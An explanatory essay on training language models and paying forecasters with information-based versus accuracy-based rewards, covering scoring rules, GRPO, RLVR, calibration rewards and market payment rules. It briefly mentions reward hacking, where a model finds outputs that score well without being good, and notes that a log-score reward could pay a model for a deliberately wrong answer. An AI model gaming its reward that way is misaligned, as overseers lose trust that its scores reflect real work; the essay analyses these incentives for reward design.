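# Rewarding learning systems for information, not only for accuracy

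## What an accuracy reward pays for and what information adds

A system that learns from rewards produces an output, receives a numerical grade for it, and changes so that outputs with high grades become more likely. Designers usually use an accuracy reward, which depends only on whether, or how nearly, the output is correct. They can instead reward information, meaning how much the output improves on the prediction anyone could have made without it. A forecaster in the Sahara who says every evening that tomorrow will be dry is nearly always right but useless. One who raises the forecast chance of rain from 1 to 30 per cent the day before a storm gives a valuable warning, even though dry weather was still more likely.

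In the 1950s, statisticians and meteorologists began working out how to reward forecasters for the probabilities they state, and economists later extended the method to groups of forecasters. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams used the same arithmetic to train language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### How a reward changes a model

Researchers call the model in training a policy because it is, mathematically, a probability distribution over outputs. For any question, it assigns a probability to every possible text, and running the model draws one text from that distribution. Training moves probability from some texts to others.

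*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used recipe for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and a grader scores each answer. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It then makes every token in an answer a little more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and a little less likely if it is negative. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the changes small.

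Suppose the model writes eight answers and the grader gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. If two are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Know What You Know* (2026) calls this advantage collapse. Adding ten points to every score would not change the training, because advantages depend only on differences between scores within the group.

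### Rewards from an automatic check

DeepSeekMath took its scores from a second model trained to judge answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, such a model learns from people's preferences between responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, replaced this model with a direct check of the answer and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is a fixed amount (10 in the Tulu runs) if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, minus the penalty for drift. For mathematics, the checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For instructions such as a length limit, a small program tests whether the text complies. Training on about 30,000 such prompts raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 42.0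 to 43.7 per cent on the harder MATH set. The 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score stayed at 93.5 per cent.

The method spread quickly after DeepSeek used it for its R1 models. The first of these, R1-Zero, learned only from rules that matched answers, ran code and checked format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). DeepSeek left out learned judges because it feared reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good. In May 2026, *AGPO* described RLVR as a dominant paradigm for improving reasoning, especially in mathematics and code.

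*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) writes out the objective for training with an accuracy reward. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, training maximises the total probability that the policy places on correct outputs. The gradient, the direction in which training pushes the model, depends only on whether an output is correct. A policy that puts a probability of 0.8 on a single correct solution therefore gets the same reward as one that spreads 0.8 over ten different correct solutions. This is relevant to diversity collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few kinds of solution.

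The reward also doesn't depend on the work behind an answer. *InfoMem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read a long document in pieces and keep notes as they go. Two attempts may reach the same correct answer, one with notes that contain only the decisive evidence and the other with notes that mix the same evidence with irrelevant material. Both receive the full reward, so the reward does not favor the better notes.

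### Scoring stated probabilities

A right-or-wrong check also ignores confidence. An answer earns the same reward whether the model is 51 or 99 per cent confident in it. Rewarding a model for the probabilities it reports takes some care, because an obvious rule can reward lying. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 0.7 chance, and her payment equals the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. If she reports a probability p of rain, her expected payment is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when she claims to be certain of rain (p = 1).

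A proper scoring rule removes that temptation, since its expected value is highest when the forecaster states her real belief. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount, Glenn Brier in 1950 was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. He proposed the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The log score, which goes back to I. J. Good in 1952, pays the logarithm of the probability given to what turned out true. Under it the same forecaster expects 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), which peaks at exactly p = 0.7. (Waghmare and Ziegel write these scores as penalties to minimise; with the sign reversed they are rewards.)

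The log score is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. A correct forecast made with certainty scores 0, one made at even odds scores −0.693, and one that gave the true outcome a chance of 1 in 100 scores −4.6. A forecast that gave the true outcome zero probability scores negative infinity. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory and links this score to Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The divergence is the average score a forecaster loses by misreporting her beliefs. If she believes 0.7 and says 0.9, she should expect to score 0.154 nats less than if she had said 0.7.

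A raw score still depends on both the forecaster's skill and how easy the question is. Meteorologists therefore compare it with the score of a reference forecast, typically the historical frequency for that place and date. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the usual comparison, a ratio that is 0 for the reference and 1 for a perfect forecast, is generally not proper. Subtracting the reference score instead preserves the incentive to forecast honestly, because the forecaster cannot influence that score.

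### Information gain

With the log score, that difference is the information gain of an output:

information gain = log p(y | x, m) − log p(y | x)

Here x is what is already available, m is the output and y is the correct answer. The second term is the baseline, which measures how well y can be predicted without m. To compute both terms with a language model, a designer gives it the question followed by the correct answer and adds up the log-probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens, once with m in the context and once without. The designer needs to know the correct answer but doesn't need to grade an answer from the model.

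| Probability of the correct answer before | After | Information gain (nats) | Chance that a sampled answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.054 | 95% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | +1.386 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | +1.386 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.405 | 60% |

The first two rows show how much the two rewards can differ. An output that raises the correct answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.95 gains 0.054 nats and earns full accuracy credit if the answer given is right, which it nearly always is. An output that raises it from 0.10 to 0.40 gains 1.386 nats, about 25 times as much, but the answer given is still more likely to be wrong than right. The accuracy reward therefore ranks the first output higher, while the information reward ranks the second higher. When the correct answer starts at 0.90, no output can gain more than 0.105 nats.

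The third row shows that the logarithm gives a rise from 1 to 4 per cent the same weight as a rise from 10 to 40, because both multiply the probability by four. Not everyone will want this property. The output in the last row does harm, but it would still receive an accuracy reward more than half the time.

In practice, runs that end in wrong answers can still have positive information gain. *CIGPO* (2026) trained agents that read evidence over several turns, then totaled the information gain in each of 3,972 runs. The total averaged 4.06 for runs that ended in a correct answer and 2.10 for those that ended in a properly formatted but wrong one. This difference is consistent with the idea that informative reading helps, but the paper cautions that the correct runs may have had easier questions.

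The baseline does not affect the ranking of outputs within a single GRPO group. All the outputs respond to the same question, so log p(y | x) is the same for each and cancels when the group average is subtracted. The difference from an accuracy reward is that a graded log-probability replaces a right-or-wrong mark. If two outputs lead to the same correct answer, but one leaves the answer's probability at 0.55 and the other at 0.95, their rewards now differ by 0.547 nats. The baseline starts to matter when it differs between outputs, as it does for successive steps in an argument or for contributors who report one after another.

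### The average gain, and why novelty is not enough

The average information gain over questions, outputs and answers is the conditional mutual information I(M;Y|X), a standard quantity in information theory. It is the average information that the output M carries about the answer Y beyond what the question X already provides. The average of −log p(y | x) is H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the answer before the output, and the average of −log p(y | x, m) is H(Y|X,M), the uncertainty that remains after it. The average gain is therefore H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,M), which is the definition of I(M;Y|X).

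Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and a hint points to the right one 80 per cent of the time. A correct hint gains log(0.8/0.5), or 0.470 nats, and a misleading one loses 0.916 nats. On average, the hint gains 0.193 nats.

All this assumes that the probabilities are right. Jeon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use the reward to train an image generator in *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models*, and they state the equality for averages taken under the model's own joint distribution. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker result that holds for any model, which is that the expected reward equals the fall in cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to what actually comes next, and it can fall without any new information. Suppose the answer to nine in ten questions is "yes", but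 a badly calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time. A stock phrase that raises this probability to 0.9 would receive an average reward of 0.368 nats, even though a phrase that never varies carries no information about any particular answer.

Information also differs from novelty. If an output is unrelated to the correct answer once x is known, then p(y | x, m) equals p(y | x) and the gain is zero, however original the output is. A reader at even odds who moves to 0.8 because of an irrelevant remark loses 0.223 nats on average, yet a reward for novelty could still reward that remark. An ordinary output can produce a large gain if it supplies information that was missing.

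How much information an observation adds depends on the baseline, sometimes entirely. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2009) describes two people who each see a separate fair coin toss and must predict whether the two tosses match. Seeing one toss alone doesn't change the probability of a match, so its gain is zero. If someone already knows the other toss, seeing this one settles the question, and the gain is 0.693 nats.

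### Three baselines and the views built on them

Researchers use three baselines. One is the system's own guess without the output. Hatamizadeh and colleagues let a model write a short thought before it predicts the next token, then compare its prediction with that of a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the thought.

Another baseline is the state of knowledge after the earlier steps. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) splits a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) into steps and credits each step with how much it reduces uncertainty. This measure uses only the model's own uncertainty, which can also fall when the model becomes confident in something false. Measuring the change in the log-probability of the correct answer avoids this problem, and the gains from the steps then add up exactly to the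 gain from the whole chain.

The last baseline is what other contributors have already supplied. In the market scoring rule that Conitzer discusses, anyone may change the current group forecast, and whoever changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one.

Proposals for what to reward differ in how much they use these ideas. The simplest is to reward accuracy alone and let useful reasoning emerge because it leads to correct answers. Economists who design payments for several forecasters would pay each one only for information the others had not already provided. A related proposal gives extra credit for correct answers that most others miss. Some researchers who train language models want to reward reasoning directly, according to how much more likely it makes the correct answer, and others apply the same test to an agent's searches and notes. Those worried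 about diversity collapse would reward a model for finding different correct answers instead of repeating one. When nobody knows the correct answer, peer prediction scores an answer by how well it helps predict other participants' answers.

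## The case for rewarding accuracy alone

Anyone who has the output and the correct answer can calculate or check an accuracy reward. An information reward also needs a baseline, which someone has to supply. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (Vitali and Pinson, 2025) describes a market in which a client buys forecasts of, for example, tomorrow's wind power from several sellers. A client who paid for improvement over its own forecast could misreport how good that forecast was, so the market would need safeguards such as audits. Vitali and Pinson avoid this problem by assuming that the client has no forecast of its own and agrees to a fixed sum before any seller submits a forecast.

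An accuracy reward also stays the same when other contributors change. If a forecaster gives a 0.8 chance to something that then happens, her log score is −0.223 whatever anyone else said. If she were rewarded instead for information gain over the group's forecast, her reward would depend on that forecast. She would gain 0.470 nats if the group was at 0.5, but only 0.065 if a colleague had already moved it to 0.75. When models train together on such a reward, an output that was highly rewarded last week may get little reward once the other models have learned to produce it.

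### Why honest payment keeps forecasters separate

A formal argument also supports this view. In *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) asked which payment rules would lead a group of forecasters to report honestly. Each forecaster stakes some money and makes a prediction, and the rule divides the pot after the event. They wanted the rule to be truthful (economists also say incentive compatible), meaning that each forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting her real belief, whatever the others report. They also wanted it to be "normal", meaning that a forecaster who changes her report in a way that raises her own expected payment cannot raise anyone else's.

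Lambert and colleagues proved that a rule with both properties must be separable. This means each forecaster's payment is a sum of terms that each depend on only one person's report and the outcome, so no term can depend on how two forecasts combine. A forecaster's payment rises with her own proper score and falls with the other forecasters' proper scores.

The proof first considers Anna's report. If the rule is truthful, her expected payment peaks when she reports her real belief. If the rule is also normal, everyone else's expected payment is lowest at that same report. The slope is zero at a peak or a trough, so a tiny change in Anna's report has no effect on anyone's expected payment. This holds whatever Ben reports, so his report cannot change the effect of Anna's, at least on average under Anna's beliefs. The same reasoning applies under Ben's beliefs. Lambert and colleagues show that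 both can be true for every pair of beliefs only if the two reports never interact, whatever the outcome, which makes the payment a sum of separate terms.

Two further requirements settle the rest of the formula. An anonymous rule ignores who the forecasters are, and a budget-balanced rule pays out exactly the money available. If there are no stakes, the only rule that meets all four requirements is:

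payment = own score − average score of the others

Vitali and Pinson use a version that starts from equal shares, so that nobody's payment is negative. With £90 to divide among three sellers who score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the payments are £34.50, £30 and £25.50. A seller's payment depends partly on the others' scores, but she cannot influence those scores, so her best strategy is the same as if only her own score counted.

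Paying forecasters for their marginal contribution breaks this pattern because it can reward exaggeration. Suppose a client averages two forecasts of rain and pays each forecaster for how much her report improves the average's Brier score. Ben says 0.5 and Anna believes 0.7. If Anna reports 0.7, the average is 0.6 and she expects to improve the score by 0.03. If she reports 0.9, the average is 0.7, which matches her belief, and she expects an improvement of 0.04. How much she should exaggerate depends on Ben's forecast. Vitali and Pinson conclude that a reward based on marginal contribution must give up at least one of the four properties.

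Of the four, normality is the easiest to question. In Conitzer's example of two coin tosses, neither toss alone helps to predict whether they match, but together they determine the answer. A client who valued information would want to pay the first observer more once the second came forward, and normality forbids that. Lambert and colleagues defend normality by arguing that a payment that depends on other people's reports should measure relative performance, so one person's improvement should count against the rest. That is reasonable for a contest, but less so for a team. Lambert and colleagues also describe a rule that is truthful, anonymous and budget-balanced but not normal. It uses the reports of half the forecasters to decide where the scores of the other half should be most sensitive. Requiring honest reports therefore doesn't by itself force a client to ignore how forecasts interact.

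The proof also assumes that forecasters care only about their expected payment, that the number of possible outcomes is finite, and that payments vary smoothly with the reports. Wind power varies continuously, and the score Vitali and Pinson use has a kink where the forecast equals the outcome, so the proof that no other rule would work doesn't strictly cover their market. They argue separately that forecasters do best under their rule by reporting truthfully.

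A proper scoring rule keeps forecasters honest only if the client pays everyone by score. When only the best forecaster wins a prize, forecasters can often improve their chances by reporting more extreme beliefs than they hold (Krause et al., 2021).

### What the wind market paid for

Vitali and Pinson tested their market on the Belgian offshore wind fleet (capacity about 2,262 megawatts). The nine sellers were computer models, each combining forecasts from one of three weather services (the European ECMWF, the American NOAA and the German DWD) with one of three machine-learning methods. The models were trained on 2024 data. For each day from March to December 2025, they forecast the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the fleet's output, and the client paid £100 in total. Seventy per cent of this rewarded long-run accuracy and the rest rewarded accuracy on the day. The market's operator combined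 the forecasts, using weights that it kept adjusting to reduce the combination's error.

With 5 per cent of submissions missing at random, the combined forecast had an average loss of 78.2 megawatts on the 50th percentile, against 82.4 for the best single seller. But sellers' payments did not follow their weights in the combination. ECMWF-QRF, which applied quantile regression forests to the European forecasts, had low weights for the 10th and 90th percentiles during most of the year, yet its monthly payments add up to £3,388.62, 68 pence less than the best-paid seller received. DWD-MLP, a neural network that used the German forecasts, had large weights, and in the summer its weight for the 50th percentile was the largest of all. It received £3,369.71, which ranked eighth among the nine sellers. Vitali and Pinson concede that this happened because the payments rewarded accuracy and not the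 information each seller brings.

The weights are only a rough guide to that information. When two forecasts are nearly identical, the operator can move weight from one to the other with little effect on the combination, so a forecast may have a low weight only because a similar one received the rest. Vitali and Pinson don't report how much worse the combination would have been without each seller. The experiment tested the combination and the payments, but its sellers were not strategic, so it didn't test whether the rule keeps real sellers honest.

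Another weakness is that payments varied little. The best- and worst-paid sellers were only about £34, or 1 per cent, apart over ten months. The score covers every error from zero to the largest possible, but real forecasts all score near the top of that range. Lambert and colleagues call this the problem of incentive calibration and give the example of predicting points in a sports game, where the scale has to cover many totals that no informed forecaster would predict. Sellers therefore have little reason to spend money on a better model. A scale that spreads out the realistic forecasts would help and would still pay for accuracy, but it would not make payments follow the information each seller adds.

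### Rewarding a language model for honest confidence

The usual reward in RLVR ignores confidence and scores a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance, so a model never loses reward by guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) addresses this through reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Its reward is still an accuracy reward in the sense that it needs no baseline and no other contributors.

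The model first reasons about the question and writes an answer. It then writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and finally states its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1. A checker sets c to 1 if the answer is correct and to 0 if it is not. The reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The first term is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and the second is the Brier score. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

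Suppose a model's best answer has a 0.3 chance of being correct. Under the ordinary reward, its average reward is 0.3, however sure it sounds. Under RLCR, if it claims to be certain, its average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1), or −0.4. If it reports a confidence of 0.3, it gets 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.09. In general, when an answer has a probability p of being correct, reporting a confidence of p gives an average reward of p², and reporting q instead lowers that average by (q − p)².

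Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being correct, reported with that confidence, earns 0.01 on average, slightly more than an answer that is sure to be wrong. Guessing with high confidence is no longer worthwhile. RLCR therefore encourages a model to report low confidence when it guesses, but doesn't encourage it to stop guessing.

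The log score would not work in place of the Brier score here, because it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than a genuine attempt. If the model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is −0.193 when p is 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more than the expected reward of any answer with less than about a 65 per cent chance of being correct. The problem arises because the model, unlike a weather forecaster, chooses what it reports a probability for, so it can choose an answer it knows to be wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that RLCR works with bounded proper scoring rules, as long as correctness is given enough weight. The log score has no lower bound, so no fixed weight on correctness is enough.

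They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Their main measure was calibration error. To compute it, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were correct. For comparison, they trained a second model to judge the ordinary model's answers and give a confidence for each. The last two columns of the table show average results on six other sets of questions.

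| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and removed most of the calibration error. On unfamiliar tasks, training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse, while training with RLCR roughly halved the calibration error. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR and the second model both had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics. The second model was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but RLCR has the practical advantage of needing only one model.

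The improvement in calibration comes mostly from the reward, not from having the model write about its uncertainty. Asking the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09, which was still far below the ordinary model's. On unfamiliar tasks, even the RLCR model sometimes gives high confidence to several answers that cannot all be correct.

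Later work keeps the Brier score. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses it with confidence that the model states about both its reasoning and its prediction.

### Five scoring rules as training rewards

In theory, a forecaster gets the best expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule by reporting the probability it believes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues) tested in August 2026 whether the choice of rule matters in training. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether a named candidate would win an election, and kept another 965 for testing. The model saw only news published before a cutoff date and had to state a probability.

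The researchers trained five copies of the model, each with a different scoring rule: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two "beta" scores, one more sensitive to errors at low probabilities and the other to errors near 0.5. Everything else in training was the same. Each copy wrote eight forecasts for each question. The researchers used a version of GRPO that left out the division by the standard deviation and the penalty for drift, because both would have distorted the scoring rule's incentives.

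Proper scoring rules can have different effects on training because they vary in how much better they score one forecast than another. If an event happens, the difference in log score between forecasts of 0.1 and 0.2 is 3.8 times the difference between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. Under the Brier score, it is only 1.9 times as large. The log score therefore trains a model more strongly to avoid giving a low probability to something that happens.

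Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to split each copy's improvement into changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is variation in the forecasts that follows the outcomes, and noise is variation that does not. The table's last three columns show the percentage by which the change in each part improved the original model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means that part got worse.

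| Reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | 0.110 | | | |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Beta, near 0.5 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 |

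All five rewards improved the forecasts, and four of them led to similar Brier scores. For every reward, lower bias accounted for the largest part of the gain. The models trained with the log and Brier scores were almost equally accurate, but the Brier-trained model gained more information and the log-trained model became less noisy. This difference matters to a user who can average many forecasts, because averaging removes noise but cannot add missing information.

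The main comparison used one training seed, which fixes a run's random choices, for each reward, so some of the differences may be luck. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three seeds each. The Brier-trained models' small lead on the Brier score disappeared (they averaged 0.1662, against 0.1651 for the log-trained models), but the difference in information and noise remained. The evidence is therefore fairly good that these two rewards produce different kinds of error in this model and on these questions, but weak for the other three rewards. The runs also used unequal amounts of computing, because the models wrote from about 360 to 2,700 tokens per forecast.

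The log score defines information gain, yet the model trained on it gained the least information of the five. This is partly because the log score also rewards less bias and less noise. Turtel and colleagues also use "information" in a narrower sense. They measured how well one model's forecasts follow the outcomes, and a model could do well on this measure with information that every other forecaster already has.

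### What a good individual score leaves unpaid

Even if outcome-only training did not harm a model's reasoning, scoring contributors individually would still ignore overlap between them. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and two advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time. Each honestly reports a probability of 0.8 for the answer she favors, so both are perfectly calibrated and expect the same score. A client who pays them by score therefore expects to pay the same total whether or not their information overlaps. If they rely on the same source and always agree, the second adds nothing, and together they supply 0.193 nats of information. If their errors are independent, they agree 68 per cent of the time, and when they agree they are right 94 per cent of the time. Together they supply 0.319 nats, about two thirds more.

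Turtel and colleagues suggest that models trained with different scoring rules might make complementary errors and so work well together, though they did not test this. Individual rewards can also help a group indirectly. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers from an RLCR model and found that weighting each vote by its stated confidence was more accurate than a simple majority vote. But neither method rewards a model for finding information the others lack.

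Payment by individual score can also reward copying. In the Belgian market, the nine sellers each received about £11 a day. If one had submitted its forecast again under a second name, it would have held two of ten roughly equal shares and earned about £20, though the client would have learned nothing new. Vitali and Pinson exclude this case by assuming every seller has a distinct identity. Lambert and colleagues prevent it by tying payments to stakes, so a forecaster who splits her stake between two accounts earns no more than before. Two unrelated forecasters who buy the same data and reach the same forecast would still both be paid in full.

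## The case for paying contributors only for what they add

A client who doesn't want to buy the same information twice can measure each report against what the group already knew. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a simple way to do this when people state probabilities.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

Hanson wanted to fix problems with two older methods, betting markets and proper scoring rules. In a betting market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. Such markets can forecast well, and the Iowa Electronic Market was more accurate than opinion polls on US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. But every bet needs someone on the other side. If only one person knows something about an event, and the others know that they know nothing about it, nobody will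 bet against her and the price will never reflect her information. A proper scoring rule works for a single forecaster, but it doesn't tell the client how to combine several forecasts that disagree.

A market scoring rule keeps one public probability. The client sets its starting value, and anyone can change it at any time. After the event, each person who made a change receives:

payment = score of the new probability − score of the old probability

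She cannot influence the old probability, so if she makes only one change, she does best by moving the probability to what she believes. The payment can be negative, so she must first deposit enough to cover her largest possible loss. Under the log score, moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.588 nats if the event happens and loses 1.609 if it doesn't. If she is right to believe 0.9, she expects to gain 0.368. (A client would multiply these figures by some sum of money.)

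Suppose contributors are paid for how much they improve the log score. One person moves the probability of an event from 0.5 to 0.7, another leaves it there, a third moves it to 0.9, and the event happens. They earn 0.336, 0 and 0.251. Each person's new probability is the next person's old one, so the scores in between cancel and the payments add up to 0.588, the improvement in score from 0.5 to 0.9. A thousand participants therefore cost the client no more than one who makes the same overall improvement. With a starting probability of 0.5, the total can never exceed 0.693.

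### Five ways to pay for the same evidence

In Hanson's market, a person's payment depends on who moved before her. Conitzer compared this arrangement with four others in a setting where agents report their evidence directly. Everyone starts with the same prior probability for each possible state of the world, and each agent's evidence rules out some states. The client can therefore work out how likely the event is given any combination of reports.

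In Conitzer's example, agents 1 and 2 hold the same evidence, which puts the probability of an event at 0.7. Agent 3 holds different evidence, which on its own also puts it at 0.7. All the evidence together puts it at 0.9, and the event happens. Conitzer doesn't specify the prior or the scoring rule, so the table uses a prior of 0.5 and the log score, which give the group a total gain of 0.588 nats. The table measures each payment relative to what the agent would receive if nobody reported anything. Because of rounding, some totals differ by 0.001 from the sum of their parts.

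| Payment rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total | Honesty is best even if an agent also knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 1.009 | nothing beyond her own evidence |
| Marginal, in order 1, 2, 3 | 0.336 | 0 | 0.251 | 0.588 | the evidence of earlier agents |
| Shapley value | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.280 | 0.588 | nothing beyond her own evidence |
| Equal group payment | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 1.763 | everyone's evidence |
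| Pivotal | 0 | 0 | 0.251 | 0.251 | everyone's evidence |

Under individual payment, each agent earns the improvement that her evidence alone makes on the prior. The client pays 1.009 for a gain of 0.588, and every further agent with the same evidence would cost another 0.336. An agent doesn't need to trust the others, because their reports don't affect her payment. But if agent 1 overheard agent 3's evidence, she would report it along with her own and expect to earn more.

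Marginal payment in a fixed order pays each agent for how much her report improves on the earlier ones. It matches Hanson's market when everyone moves once and can tell from the probability what the earlier participants knew. The client pays exactly what the group gained, but each agent's share depends on her luck in the order. In the order 3, 2, 1, agent 1 would earn nothing and agent 2 would earn 0.251. An agent who knew what later agents would report would also want to report it first.

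The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, removes the luck of the order by averaging an agent's marginal payment over every possible order. Agent 3 earns 0.336 in the third of orders where she comes first and 0.251 in the rest, so her average is 0.280. Agents 1 and 2 share the remaining 0.308.

This rule can still reward copying. If only agents 1 and 3 took part, each would earn 0.294. If agent 1 also reported her evidence under a second name, her two identities would together earn 0.308, and agent 3's payment would fall to 0.280, because agent 3 would be less likely to come first, when her evidence earns the most. More copies would bring agent 1's total closer to 0.336, but never above it. Copying can also lower an agent's payment. In the earlier example of predicting whether two coin tosses match, each observer has a Shapley payment of 0.347. An observer who copied her report would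 receive only 0.231 in total, because the other observer's report would more often complete the pair.

Equal group payment gives every agent the full value of the group's improvement. Agent 1 gains nothing by repeating agent 3's evidence, since agent 3 reports it anyway. But an agent who reports nothing earns as much as the others, and the client pays for the same improvement three times.

Pivotal payment keeps the incentive of equal group payment and stops paying people who add nothing:

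payment = score with everyone's evidence − score with everyone's evidence except hers

Without agent 3, the probability would be 0.7 instead of 0.9, so agent 3 earns 0.251. Agents 1 and 2 have the same evidence, so removing either one would leave the probability at 0.9, and both earn nothing. Economists developed this approach in the 1970s to make people report honestly what they want from a collective decision. The best-known case is an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid (Parkes, 2004, *On Learnable Mechanism Design*).

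### Why pivotal payment keeps agents honest

An agent's report doesn't affect the second term of the pivotal formula, so she can raise her payment only by raising the first term, the group's score. Because the scoring rule is proper, the expected score is highest when the client's final probability equals the event's probability given all the evidence. If the agent reports honestly, the client will calculate that probability. A false report can at best leave it unchanged. The argument still holds if the agent knows what everyone else knows.

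Unlike individual payment, paying agents only for what they add requires the other agents to be honest. If agent 2 has lied, agent 1 may do better with a false report that cancels the lie.

The client must also interpret the evidence correctly, including when a search finds nothing. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening. An inspector finds proof half the time when it is going to happen and never when it isn't. If she finds no proof, both outcomes are still possible, but the event's probability falls to one third. Conitzer handles this by including how agents get their evidence in the state of the world, so that "I looked and found nothing" counts as evidence.

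This requirement explains why Anna exaggerated her forecast of rain under marginal payment in the earlier example. She was correcting for the client's averaging, and would have had no reason to exaggerate if the client had combined the evidence correctly. Pivotal payment doesn't contradict the proof that honest payments must keep forecasters separate, because that proof assumes one person's better report can't raise another's payment. Pivotal payment doesn't meet this condition, since in the example with two coin tosses, the second observer's report raises the first observer's payment from 0 to 0.693.

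Conitzer also proved that pivotal payment is the only rule with two plausible properties. First, when nobody else reports anything, an agent earns the improvement her evidence makes on the prior. Second, the payment for two pieces of evidence equals the payment for one alone plus the payment for the other once someone else has reported the first. In the three-agent example, both pieces together are worth 0.588 and one alone is worth 0.336, so the second piece must earn the difference, 0.251, when another agent has already reported the first.

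Payments with these properties no longer add up to what the group gained. In the three-agent example, the client pays 0.251 for an improvement of 0.588. If agents 1 and 2 each spent money to obtain their evidence, neither gets any of it back, so neither would want to collect evidence that someone else might also find. Agent 1 could profit by paying agent 2 to keep quiet, because she would then earn 0.251 herself. In the coin-toss example, the client overpays, giving each observer 0.693 when the group gained 0.693 in total. Pivotal payment makes copying pointless, but someone with complementary evidence can still gain from a false identity. A person who saw both tosses would earn 0.693 under one name, but 1.386 if she reported each toss under a different name.

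### Separating evidence from probabilities

All these rules except individual payment require the client to know how pieces of evidence combine, and the agents' stated probabilities don't reveal this. The two advisers who each reported 0.8, for example, might have used the same source or made independent errors. Conitzer proved that any pattern is possible as long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1, so two pieces of evidence that each favor the event could count against it when combined.

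He therefore suggested splitting the work between information agents, who have evidence but may not be able to turn it into a probability, and probability agents, who can judge evidence but may have none of their own. In an election forecast, an information agent might be a friend of a candidate's staff who has noticed that the staff are highly motivated. A probability agent might be a retired campaign manager who knows how much motivation matters.

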